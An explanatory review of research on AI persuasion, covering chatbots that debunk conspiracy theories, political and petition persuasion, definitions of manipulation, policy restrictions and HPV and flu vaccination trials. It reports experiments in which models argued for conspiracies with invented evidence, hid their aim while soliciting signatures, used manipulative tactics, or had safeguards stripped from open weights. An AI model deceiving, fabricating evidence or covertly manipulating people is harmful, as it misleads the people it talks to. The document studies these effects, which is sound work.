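# AI persuasion for debunking and health messaging, and whether to restrict the capability

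## Why is AI persuasion called dual-use?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, intend or do. Most of the research concerns chatbots that run on large language models, systems that learn to produce text from vast amounts of it. "Dual-use" comes from arms control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military applications. Researchers now apply the term to AI that can do good or harm depending on who uses it, and persuasion fits it unusually well. Simon (2026) points out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that a public body could use a persuasive chatbot to help people quit smoking or give up a harmful conspiracy theory, but a politician, a cult or a swindler could use one too.

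### How a persuasive chatbot works

An ordinary chatbot follows a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator writes and the user normally never sees. The operator can make the chatbot a persuader by using this prompt to name a position and instruct the model to argue for it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They instructed it to "very effectively persuade" people to drop a conspiracy theory they believed in. Each participant first wrote down the theory and the evidence for it. The researchers gave the model that text as the opening message, along with the person's rating of how likely the theory was to be true, so the first reply already dealt with that person's own reasons. Three rounds of exchange followed, lasting about eight minutes.

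A chatbot can respond to the objections a person raises, while a leaflet can only address objections its writer anticipated. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations on British political issues with a 200-word written message from the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with its GPT-4.5.

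This set-up works for false positions as well as true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested it both for and against conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. One prompt told the model to build the strongest case that a conspiracy theory is true, argue as a confident expert and keep going if the person changed the subject. It also allowed the model to invent evidence. For debunking, the team used the same prompt but told the model to argue against the theory. One participant in the pro-conspiracy group initially put the likelihood that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour at 49 out of 100. That rose to 99 after a conversation in which GPT-4o endorsed the idea and made up evidence for it, then fell to 10 after a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. Few people move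 that far, and the average shift towards the conspiracy in that experiment was about 12 points.

Costello and colleagues suspect the method can persuade people of both true and false claims because people respond to what looks like fact and can't check it during a chat.

### How researchers measure the effect

Studies usually measure persuasion with a slider from 0 to 100. In the conspiracy experiments, 0 means "definitely false", 50 "uncertain" and 100 "definitely true". In political experiments, participants rate how much they agree with a statement. People answer before the conversation and again straight after it. Their answers can change for reasons other than the argument, such as having spent ten minutes thinking about the subject. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a control group, which talks with the model about something neutral or has no persuasive conversation,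 and compare the two groups. Some studies omit the control group. The 2026 conspiracy experiments did so because earlier trials had found almost no change among people who chatted about an unrelated topic.

The same result can look quite different depending on the unit. In the first experiment of the 2024 study, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their conspiracy theory than among the control group. As a share of where they started, the belief of those who discussed it fell by about 21%, against 1% for the controls. The effect was also 1.15 standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Standard deviations make it possible to compare studies that use different scales, but they depend on the sample. A shift of 12.3 points came to 0.79 standard deviations in the second 2024 experiment, while 12.1 points came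 to 1.06 in one of the 2026 experiments. The point figures are easier to interpret. (Those for 2024 are as first published. In September 2026 the authors corrected the data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers where the article had 2,190, and the overall fall is still about 20%.)

Simon compares a ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

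Some researchers contact participants again later to check whether the effect lasts. Costello and colleagues did so after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant fading. About 14% of participants never answered the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their old belief, an effect of 12.7 points would remain. Hackenburg and colleagues found that changes in political opinion were less durable, with between 36% and 42% of the original effect left among their British participants after a month.

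All these numbers come from paid participants. They measure how a conversation affects people who are already in it, but they don't measure how many people would start one, or stay in it, without being paid.

### Belief, intention and behaviour

Moving a slider on a survey takes no effort, and a person can accept that a vaccine is safe, intend to get it and never book the appointment. The survey *Factors associated with the transformation of intention into action in influenza vaccination* covered 547 healthcare professionals, who had good reason to know the arguments. Of the 316 who intended to have a flu vaccine, 220 had one and 96 did not. Another 31 had the vaccine without having intended to. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong* cites a similar finding from a review of 47 experiments, in which a medium-to-large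 change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. A chatbot that raises people's intention to vaccinate therefore probably raises vaccination by less.

However, AI persuasion can affect behaviour and belief differently, not just to different degrees. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave British adults the chance to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses after talking to a model. The model had been instructed to get their signatures without revealing that aim. In the larger of two experiments, the share who signed was 19.7 percentage points higher than in a control group. Support for the petitions also rose, by a modest 0.15 standard deviations. But the prompts that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. A prompt that told the model to supply facts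 about the issue was among the best of eight at raising support and the worst at getting people to sign.

The researchers found no correlation between the two effects in either experiment, but they could have missed a weak one because they had only fifteen conditions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other. Still, an exploratory analysis suggests that the effects are distinct. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Campaigners treat these as separate jobs, persuasion and mobilisation, and a study that measures only belief can miss mobilisation.

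### Fair means and true conclusions

People often judge persuasion by whether it had a good result, which is a different question from whether its methods were fair. Popular examples tend not to separate the two. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced its recent research on persuasion with one such example. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts an AI model that gives someone the facts for a well-informed healthcare decision with another that uses fear to pressure the person into a decision that damages their health. Because the method and the result change together, the example doesn't help us judge an AI that frightens people into a decision that is good for them.

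*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that a person could in principle resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken a person's control over their own decision. The paper also distinguishes process harm, which lies in the method, from outcome harm, which lies in what happens afterwards. Manipulation always involves some process harm, but either method can cause outcome harm. For example, someone may be rationally persuaded to cook a child a nutritious meal with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

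An AI can use invented evidence to argue for a true conclusion. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, the debunking model was also allowed to invent evidence, and sometimes did. An automated fact-check rated 4.5% of the standard GPT-4o's debunking claims false, and 11.8% of those from a version without safeguards. Someone could leave such a conversation with a more accurate belief but a made-up reason for holding it. An AI can also argue for a false conclusion with a misleading selection of true statements, which is called paltering. This is harder to classify because checking each statement would reveal no errors. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, it would count as manipulation because it misrepresents the evidence as a whole.

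Emotion isn't a reliable sign of manipulation either. A doctor who accurately describes what measles can do to a small child may well frighten the parents, and that fear is part of understanding the risk. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotion has a proper place in reasoning. They also concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", since real conversations mix the two methods. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body.

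In a later DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, holding that rational persuasion requires transparent goals. The petition experiment did not meet it, even when the cause was child poverty, because the model was instructed to hide its goal. The study also measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from how often people changed their minds or behaviour. Across 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, the frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict their success. This matters for regulation because the European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A manipulative attempt that changes nothing may therefore fall outside the ban, even though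 it wronged the person it targeted.

### Kinds of restriction, and four tests

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes several points at which a developer can intervene on a capability like this. Three of them recur in the debate over persuasion.

A capability limit makes the model worse at the task. OpenAI did this with its image generator DALL-E 2 by removing violent and sexual images from the training data. A capability limit on persuasion would make the model argue less effectively for every user. A use restriction leaves the skill in place but forbids certain purposes, with filters, refusals or account bans to enforce the rule. An access control decides who may use the skill, for example through identity checks like those banks run on new customers. Labels and disclosure duties warn the audience without restricting the model or its users.

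Any of these measures can be judged by which harmful uses it stops, which good uses it prevents, who can evade it, and who ends up with more power.

Measures that reduce misuse of AI can also reduce legitimate use, a conflict Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They express it as the product of two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio compares how strongly a measure reduces misuse with how strongly it reduces legitimate use. If the product is above 1, the measure prevents more harm than benefit.

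Suppose, for illustration, that there is one harmful persuasive conversation for every fifty good ones, and that each harmful one does ten times as much damage as a good one does good. The value ratio is then 10/50, or 0.2. A filter that blocks 60% of the harmful conversations and 6% of the good ones has a targetedness ratio of 10. The product of the two ratios is 2, which is above 1, so the filter is worth having. If it still blocks 60% of the harmful conversations but also blocks 30% of the good ones, targetedness drops to 2 and the product to 0.4, so the filter does more harm than good.

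The debunking and pro-conspiracy prompts of 2026 differed only in their target, so a filter that looks for persuasive style would catch both about equally. To separate them, it would have to judge which conclusion is true, which is feasible for chemtrails but much less so for a dispute about tax or immigration. Anderljung and Hazell argue that measures closer to the eventual harm are usually better targeted, because more is known by then about what the person is doing. They favour limits on the capability itself where later measures are too weak, the possible harm is very large, or a precise limit is available.

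How easily people can evade restrictions depends heavily on who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter requests and close accounts. Once people can download the weights, they can often remove the safeguards. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, deleting a few lines of code disabled the safety filter. Small downloadable models can also be made more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and had a second model choose the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies at every turn. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 percentage points to about 9, matching that of a far larger commercial model from 2024.

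If the largest models persuade best, the companies and governments that control them gain an advantage over everyone else, but if small models can catch up with the right tuning, many more groups gain it, including some that run covert influence operations. Restrictions can shift the advantage either way. Access controls concentrate the capability among approved users and the developer, which decides whom to approve and needs no approval itself. A rule that binds only commercial chatbots could put a health agency that obeys it at a disadvantage against a propagandist with a modified open-weight model.

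## How well do AI conversations correct conspiracy beliefs?

Costello and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced conspiracy beliefs among people who already held them. The effect was far larger than the average of 0.16 standard deviations in a meta-analysis they cite of 273 earlier results, although much of that earlier work tried to build general resistance or tested people regardless of what they believed. Counter-evidence had mostly achieved little before 2024, as many psychologists would expect. They think people believe conspiracy theories because they want the certainty, sense of control or place in a group that the theories offer.

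### The 2024 experiments

The researchers ran two main experiments with paid American volunteers. The first started with 1,055 people who matched the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity, and 72% of them described a conspiracy theory they believed. The second started with 2,286 people. The control group talked with the model about firefighters, American healthcare or whether cats make better companions than dogs.

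One participant thought Princess Diana had died in a plot to let Prince Charles remarry. As in every conversation, GPT-4 Turbo first summarized the participant's account in one sentence, which the participant rated. The model then responded that Charles did not remarry until eight years after the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024). The delay weakens the supposed motive, though it doesn't establish what caused the crash. A general article about Diana's death might not mention the delay, because most readers would have no reason to care about it. The participant could reply with more evidence, and rated the same sentence again at the end.

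Conversations with the AI reduced belief by about a fifth on average. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the controls, and so no longer believed it. The other 73% still leaned towards the theory or were undecided. The reduction in belief was statistically significant for all but one of the 12 most common kinds of theory. It was 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and 11.8 points for those about COVID-19.

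Belief fell least among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. The drop was 5.8 points relative to the controls, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 11. Among people who endorsed nearly all of 15 well-known conspiracy theories, belief still fell by 9.1 points. The effect was smaller for people with little trust in AI or in institutions, but the researchers found no subgroup in which the conversations failed altogether.

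The conversations also reduced belief in theories they had not covered. Average belief in the 15 well-known theories fell by about 3 points after the conversation and was still 2.5 points below its starting level two months later. Participants became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join protests in support of the theory did not change significantly, but few had intended to join one to begin with.

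The team hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims in a sample of conversations covering 11 kinds of conspiracy theory. The checker rated 127 claims true and one misleading. The sample was small for a study with more than a thousand debunking conversations, but it gives no sign that the model was persuading people with false claims.

In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the study, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the editors investigate. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the authors had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Their corrected analysis left the main result essentially unchanged. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* includes a more reassuring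 comment from Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not one of the authors. He said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments at Dartmouth College.

### Why it works

A chatbot might change someone's mind because it supplies facts, but also because it is polite, tireless and long-winded, or because people may think it is neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time. They divided 1,290 conspiracy believers among eight versions of the experiment, all using GPT-4. The experiment had no control group, so the table shows how far each group's belief fell from its own starting point.

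| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original dialogue) | 10.9 |
| Told the model to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the model to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Left the participant's own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 |
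| Took the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| Told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. Without facts, the model told stories, drew analogies and appealed to feelings. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, yet it built as much rapport as the original. The version that only informed people worked as well as the original despite being much colder, so warmth seems to contribute little.

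The facts the model gave were often mundane. For example, a horizontal rod held out the flag on the moon, and a moon landing hoax would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for more than fifty years. When the researchers asked participants whose belief had fallen what persuaded them, most mentioned facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

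The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half the total effect, so it could have missed smaller contributions from tone or framing. The version without facts also removed several things at once, including citations and precise detail. The experiment supports the view that people respond to specific, relevant, factual-sounding argument. It doesn't show that the facts have to be true, and the reverse experiments, in which models argued for conspiracy theories, suggest that they don't.

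A second experiment in the same paper, with 903 people and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, by 11.8 after a single message written for that person, and by 1.4 after a chat about something else. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect. Most of the benefit seems to come from a tailored first reply, which would be much easier to build into a search engine than a full dialogue. However, the person still has to explain what they believe and why before the AI can write that reply.

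### Does it matter who seems to be talking?

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and found no significant difference in how much their beliefs changed. Some researchers had expected people to change their minds more easily with an AI, because it has no political side and they would not be embarrassed to back down in front of it. All 955 participants actually talked to GPT-4o. About half discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest discussed a non-conspiracy belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Conspiracy beliefs fell by 10 points and the other beliefs by 5, with no significant difference between the AI and expert labels for either kind.

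Not everyone in the "expert" group believed the label. In written comments, 45% of the group clearly referred to a human and 21% suspected an AI. More than 40% of all participants dropped out, and the share was higher in the expert group. The result held when the researchers assumed that the dropouts had not changed their beliefs.

A more recent study by a separate team found that the label did matter, but in the opposite direction from what they had predicted. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) recruited 554 British and American adults who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory. Some talked with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 knowing it was an AI. Others were told that the same model was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretence, the researchers added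 typing delays and occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only in office hours.

Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 when they thought they were talking to a human. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been more trusting in general. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health makes people warier of AI, or that people have grown warier of chatbots since the earlier experiments. Either way, an openly artificial debunker still worked, on a group chosen for its hostility to vaccines. (Whether such conversations lead anyone to get vaccinated is the subject of the next section.)

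### Prejudice, elections and breaking news

Most of the theories in the 2024 experiments were old and distant from most people's lives. The assassination of John F. Kennedy was the most common topic. Researchers have since tried the method on beliefs tied to prejudice or party loyalty, and on beliefs about events so recent that few facts were available.

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested 1,224 Americans who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. They reported the results in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Belief fell by 13.1 points more among people who talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than in a control group, which is close to the 2024 result. The study also shows why a standard rebuttal often fails to address a believer's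 own reasons. Among the 112 people who described the "Great Replacement", the theory that a hidden plot is replacing white Christians, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one person.

The conversations had no overall effect on how favourably people viewed Jews, but among the 266 participants who began with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points relative to the control group. The most committed believers changed their beliefs less than others. The researchers estimated that roughly half the original change in belief remained after about five weeks. Average belief in the debunking group fell from 82 to 67 and then rose only to 70, but belief in the control group also drifted down in the meantime, which narrowed the gap between the groups. The 2024 result, in which the effect didn't fade at all, may be the exception.

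Election denial was much harder to correct. *Dialogues on Democracy* describes two experiments before the 2024 US presidential election with about 1,800 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in 2020. *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, reports that a factual conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's confidence in their own fraud claim by 4.4 points and their belief that fraud had changed the outcome by 3.6 points, compared with a chat about cats and dogs. The factual conversation did not reduce belief that fraud had changed the outcome significantly more than one in which a model asserted, without facts, that the election had not been rigged. Adapting the argument to each person's values didn't help either.

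The reason for such a small effect is unclear. In the 2024 experiments, people who chose election fraud as their theory moved by more than 10 points. The later participants came from Lucid, a survey company whose respondents tend to pay less attention, but the 2024 team found an 11-point effect in a smaller version of its experiment on Lucid. The later participants were also all Republicans, with an average age of 56, and another election was approaching. That could have made it harder for them to concede the point. According to the abstract, the firmest deniers moved most, but initial belief made no significant difference in most of the supplementary analyses.

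*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a University of Maryland student thesis, found no effect in a smaller test with 25 participants, 15 of whom discussed election fraud. The thesis attributes this result to beliefs rooted in distrust and partisan identity, but a test this small would almost certainly have missed an effect of 4 points.

Breaking news is a different problem, because a model can't cite evidence that doesn't exist yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which Google's Gemini models debunked conspiracy theories about recent events. The first, with 472 believers analysed, took place in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The second, with 1,042, followed the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk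 in September 2025. Belief fell by 7.0 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 7.5 more in the second. The conversations also reduced belief more than a list of 15 checked facts about the event.

Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump. In conversations about that shooting, the model relied less on evidence and more on caution, telling people that unanswered questions aren't proof of a plot and that they should wait for reliable sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in those conversations the model argued much as it did about older theories. The similar results complicate the idea that facts account for nearly all of the persuasion. Costello and colleagues suggest that new beliefs may not be firmly held yet, and that believers have little evidence to defend them with.

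Debunking conversations reduced suspicion about a later event in one experiment but not in another. Two months after the first Trump shooting, police caught a second would-be assassin. Participants who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second attempt. In the Kirk experiment, participants discussed his death with the model. A month later, they were just as suspicious as the controls about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan.

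### Would it work outside a paid survey?

Participants in these studies may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. A control conversation about cats doesn't rule this out, because only the debunking group can tell which answer the researchers want. The antisemitism study therefore included a third group, who read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory but got no arguments against it. The full conversation reduced belief by 9.3 points more than this warning did, so the warning accounts for only about 4 points of the 13-point reduction. Eight minutes of argument may put more pressure on people to please the researchers than a one-paragraph warning does. But participants who knew from the start that the AI would try to change their minds did not change their beliefs more than the others did, and politeness is unlikely to explain answers given two months later.

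It is harder to know whether paid volunteers resemble the believers who worry governments. The volunteers in the mechanism experiments signed up without knowing the subject, and few left when they found out, so they weren't only people curious about being proved wrong. Many also held their theories firmly. Even so, people who answer surveys for pay may differ from those who organise around a conspiracy theory, and none of these experiments recruited activists. The samples were also largely American. Social support for a belief appears to be less of an obstacle than one might expect. Among people who said nearly everyone close to them shared their theory, the conversation still reduced belief by 7.3 points.

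The biggest gap in the evidence is whether people who believe conspiracy theories would choose to have the conversation without being paid. Costello and colleagues' public version, DebunkBot, is free to use on its own website and now runs on Gemini. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot uses AI to make belief in conspiracy theories crumble* (2026), teachers have used it in lessons on critical thinking. The university gives no figures for how many people use it or how many of them believe a conspiracy theory beforehand. Classroom use is also weak evidence, since the teacher chooses the tool and the pupils may not believe any conspiracy theories.

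Rabb and colleagues call engagement a central challenge. They propose building debunking into search engines and social media, advertising it, or asking people whom believers trust to recommend it. They also warn that believers may see the chatbot as part of the plot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people led to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A government that promoted a debunking chatbot could therefore put off the people it most wanted to reach. A relative or friend might do better, for instance by asking the model for the relevant evidence and raising it in person.

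In the 2024 experiments, 1.2% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The AI conversations did not significantly reduce their belief, and the effect differed significantly from that on other participants. But this group was so small that the estimate ranged from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

MK Ultra is also an easy case, because the evidence is public and the model has learned it. The model could not distinguish a real plot that nobody has yet exposed from any other rumour, so its advice to wait for reliable sources would help the plotters, at least for a while. Costello and colleagues hope that debunking would fail against a real conspiracy, but they limit this hope to cases where relevant evidence is available.

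Models can also get basic facts wrong. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the model told people that Kirk had not been murdered. He had been killed about a week earlier, and participants had just been asked for their thoughts on it, so they had good reason to distrust the reply. They would have found a mistake about the melting point of steel much harder to spot.

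## Do AI conversations lead more people to vaccinate?

Talking with a chatbot makes hesitant parents more willing to vaccinate their children, but reading official health material increases their willingness about as much. There is less evidence that chatbots increase actual vaccination, and it comes mainly from chatbots that answer people's questions. The largest trials concern the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. Children usually get this vaccine by their early teens, so their parents decide.

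### Chatbots against official leaflets

Many studies compare a persuasive chatbot with no message or with a chat about something unrelated. But health agencies already publish leaflets and web pages, so they need to know whether a chatbot would improve on those. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Each had a child aged 11 to 17 (12 to 17 in Britain) who, as far as the parent knew, had not had the HPV vaccine.

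The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One received no message, and another read 589 to 680 words from their own country's health agency. The other two groups talked with GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for hesitating. One version gave fairly long replies in the model's usual style. The other was more conversational and kept each reply to three sentences. Parents had to spend at least three minutes on the text or the chat.

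Immediately afterwards, parents who had read the official material rated themselves 13.5 points more likely to vaccinate within a year than those who had received no message, according to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026). The effect was 0.53 standard deviations for the official material, 0.48 for the standard chatbot and 0.33 for the chattier one. The standard chatbot's result was not clearly different from that of the official material, while the chattier one's was about 5 points lower. All these effects shrank within weeks, and after 45 days only the parents who had read the official material were still ahead of the no-message group, by 5.9 points.

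Neither the chatbots nor the text increased the number of parents who reported that their child had received the vaccine. The researchers had asked parents about the next twelve months but followed up for only six weeks, so they would have missed any child vaccinated later.

A larger American trial, reported in *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, also found little difference between a chatbot and a leaflet. In October 2025, researchers recruited 7,368 people who either had an unvaccinated child or had no children yet, and who rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 out of 100. GPT-4 Turbo, with no special training, tried to persuade one group. A second group read a leaflet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and a third talked with the model about an unrelated topic.

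Compared with the unrelated chat, the persuasive conversation raised people's intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points and a daughter by 7.7. The brochure raised it by 8.0 and 5.5 points. The chatbot's lead over the brochure, about 2 points, was not statistically significant. An independent AI model checked all 15,559 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims and rated about 60 of them (0.4%) medically inaccurate.

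The chatbot may still suit some people much better than a brochure. It was significantly more likely than the brochure to raise a person's intention to vaccinate by more than 30 points. The researchers did not plan that analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. But it makes sense that a parent with one specific worry would gain most from a reply that addresses it.

In an earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo beat a CDC brochure by 4 points for sons and 3.5 for daughters. But Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* that participants had to spend only one minute on the brochure and spent an average of twelve with the chatbot. Some researchers still treat dialogue as the better format. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, for example, cites studies in which chatbots improved vaccine confidence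 and intentions more than static information did. The two larger HPV trials suggest that this advantage depends on how much of the static information people read.

### A chatbot in Chinese schools

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, measured what parents did as well as what they intended. The study took place in ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province, in areas where families pay for the HPV vaccine themselves. The researchers randomly assigned half of 180 classes to a group whose parents could use a chatbot whenever they liked for two weeks, while parents in the other half had only the usual local vaccine promotion. The final analysis covered 2,671 parents of girls mostly aged 12 to 15.

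The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and used retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searched a database for passages relevant to the parent's question and based its answer on them. The information came from Chinese health authorities, and public health experts had checked it. It covered safety, effectiveness, common rumours, prices, clinic locations and how to book. Parents could choose between an "expert", which gave detailed answers with references, and a "nurse", which gave simpler, warmer ones.

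After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment to do so, compared with 1.8% in the control group. Most of these parents had only booked. The daughter had been vaccinated in 17 of the 92 cases in the chatbot group and one of the 25 in the control group.

The researchers confirmed the vaccinations from official records but relied on parents' reports for the bookings. Parents knew whether they had been offered the chatbot, and some may have wanted to give the school the answer it hoped for. The version of the vaccine most parents preferred was in short supply, often with a wait of six months or more, and the trial ended too soon to show how many girls with appointments were eventually vaccinated.

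Coordinators sent the chatbot group a link every four days but sent the control group no equivalent reminder. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these messages alone may have increased interest in the vaccine.

The chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate. The share who were willing fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. The researchers had first planned to treat willingness as a main outcome, but made it a secondary one after gaining access to vaccination records. Knowledge improved in the chatbot group, from 6.3 to 7.1 on a ten-point test, and barely changed in the control group. And 49% of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the control group. The chatbot seems to have helped already willing parents take the next step, much as the model in the petition experiment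 gained most of its extra signatures from people who already supported the cause.

### Why the results differ

The three trials asked different questions, as the table shows.

| Trial | Chatbot | Comparison | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | GPT-4o told to encourage vaccination, for at least 3 minutes | Official material, or no message | Intention and reported vaccination, up to 45 days | Official material did at least as well; no rise in vaccination |
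| *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* | GPT-4 Turbo told to persuade | CDC brochure, or an unrelated chat | Intention | Chatbot and brochure both raised intention; no significant difference between them |
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-4 answering questions from a checked database, available for two weeks | Usual local promotion | Vaccine received or booked | 7.1% with the chatbot, 1.8% without |

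Hou and colleagues gave no group a leaflet, so their result shows only that offering the chatbot was better than adding nothing. Regular links to a good web page with clinic details might have done as well. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, senior author on the three-country trial, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026) that comparing a chatbot with nothing "isn’t really a fair test".

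Conversation length probably explains less than one might expect. Chinese parents had access for two weeks, but they typically logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about the minimum that Sehgal and colleagues required. However, the parents could choose when to use the chatbot and what to ask. Safety and side effects accounted for 24% of their questions, and age and eligibility for 13%. Many also asked about cost, availability and how to book.

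The parents also differed in how willing they were to vaccinate at the start. In the three-country trial, the average parent put the chance of vaccinating at 27 out of 100. Nearly three-quarters of the Chinese parents were already willing, but few girls in China had received the vaccine, partly because it was expensive and scarce. Practical information can help a parent who wants the vaccine but hasn't arranged it, and does much less for one who doesn't want it. Sehgal and colleagues also gave parents a link to a pharmacy's booking page, and neither the chatbots nor the official text led more of them to click on it.

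Sehgal and colleagues (2025) suggest two further reasons. Trust in AI is more than twice as high in China as in the countries they studied. Their own trial took place in spring 2025, when the US government was putting out more unreliable information about vaccines.

A different choice of outcome could have reversed either study's main finding. Hou and colleagues would have reported that the chatbot failed if they had measured only willingness. If Sehgal and colleagues had measured only immediate intention, with no message as the only comparison, they would have reported a success.

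### Flu, pneumonia, measles and COVID-19

Trials with older people in Hong Kong, who can get flu and pneumococcal vaccines for free, also suggest that answering questions can raise vaccination rates. Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave 45 people aged 65 or over a month's access to a GPT-4o chatbot that answered questions about flu vaccination from a prepared database. Three months after the start, 15 (33%) had received the vaccine, compared with 8 of 55 (15%) in a comparison group. Everyone who reported a vaccination produced a receipt.

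This was a small study without random assignment. The comparison group came from a separate survey of health behaviour, and the chatbot group had an extra phone interview after a month that could have served as a reminder. In the chatbot group, 15 of the people who used the chatbot got the vaccine, and none of the eight who never opened it did. That doesn't prove the chatbot caused the difference, because people who were keener on the vaccine may also have been keener to ask about it.

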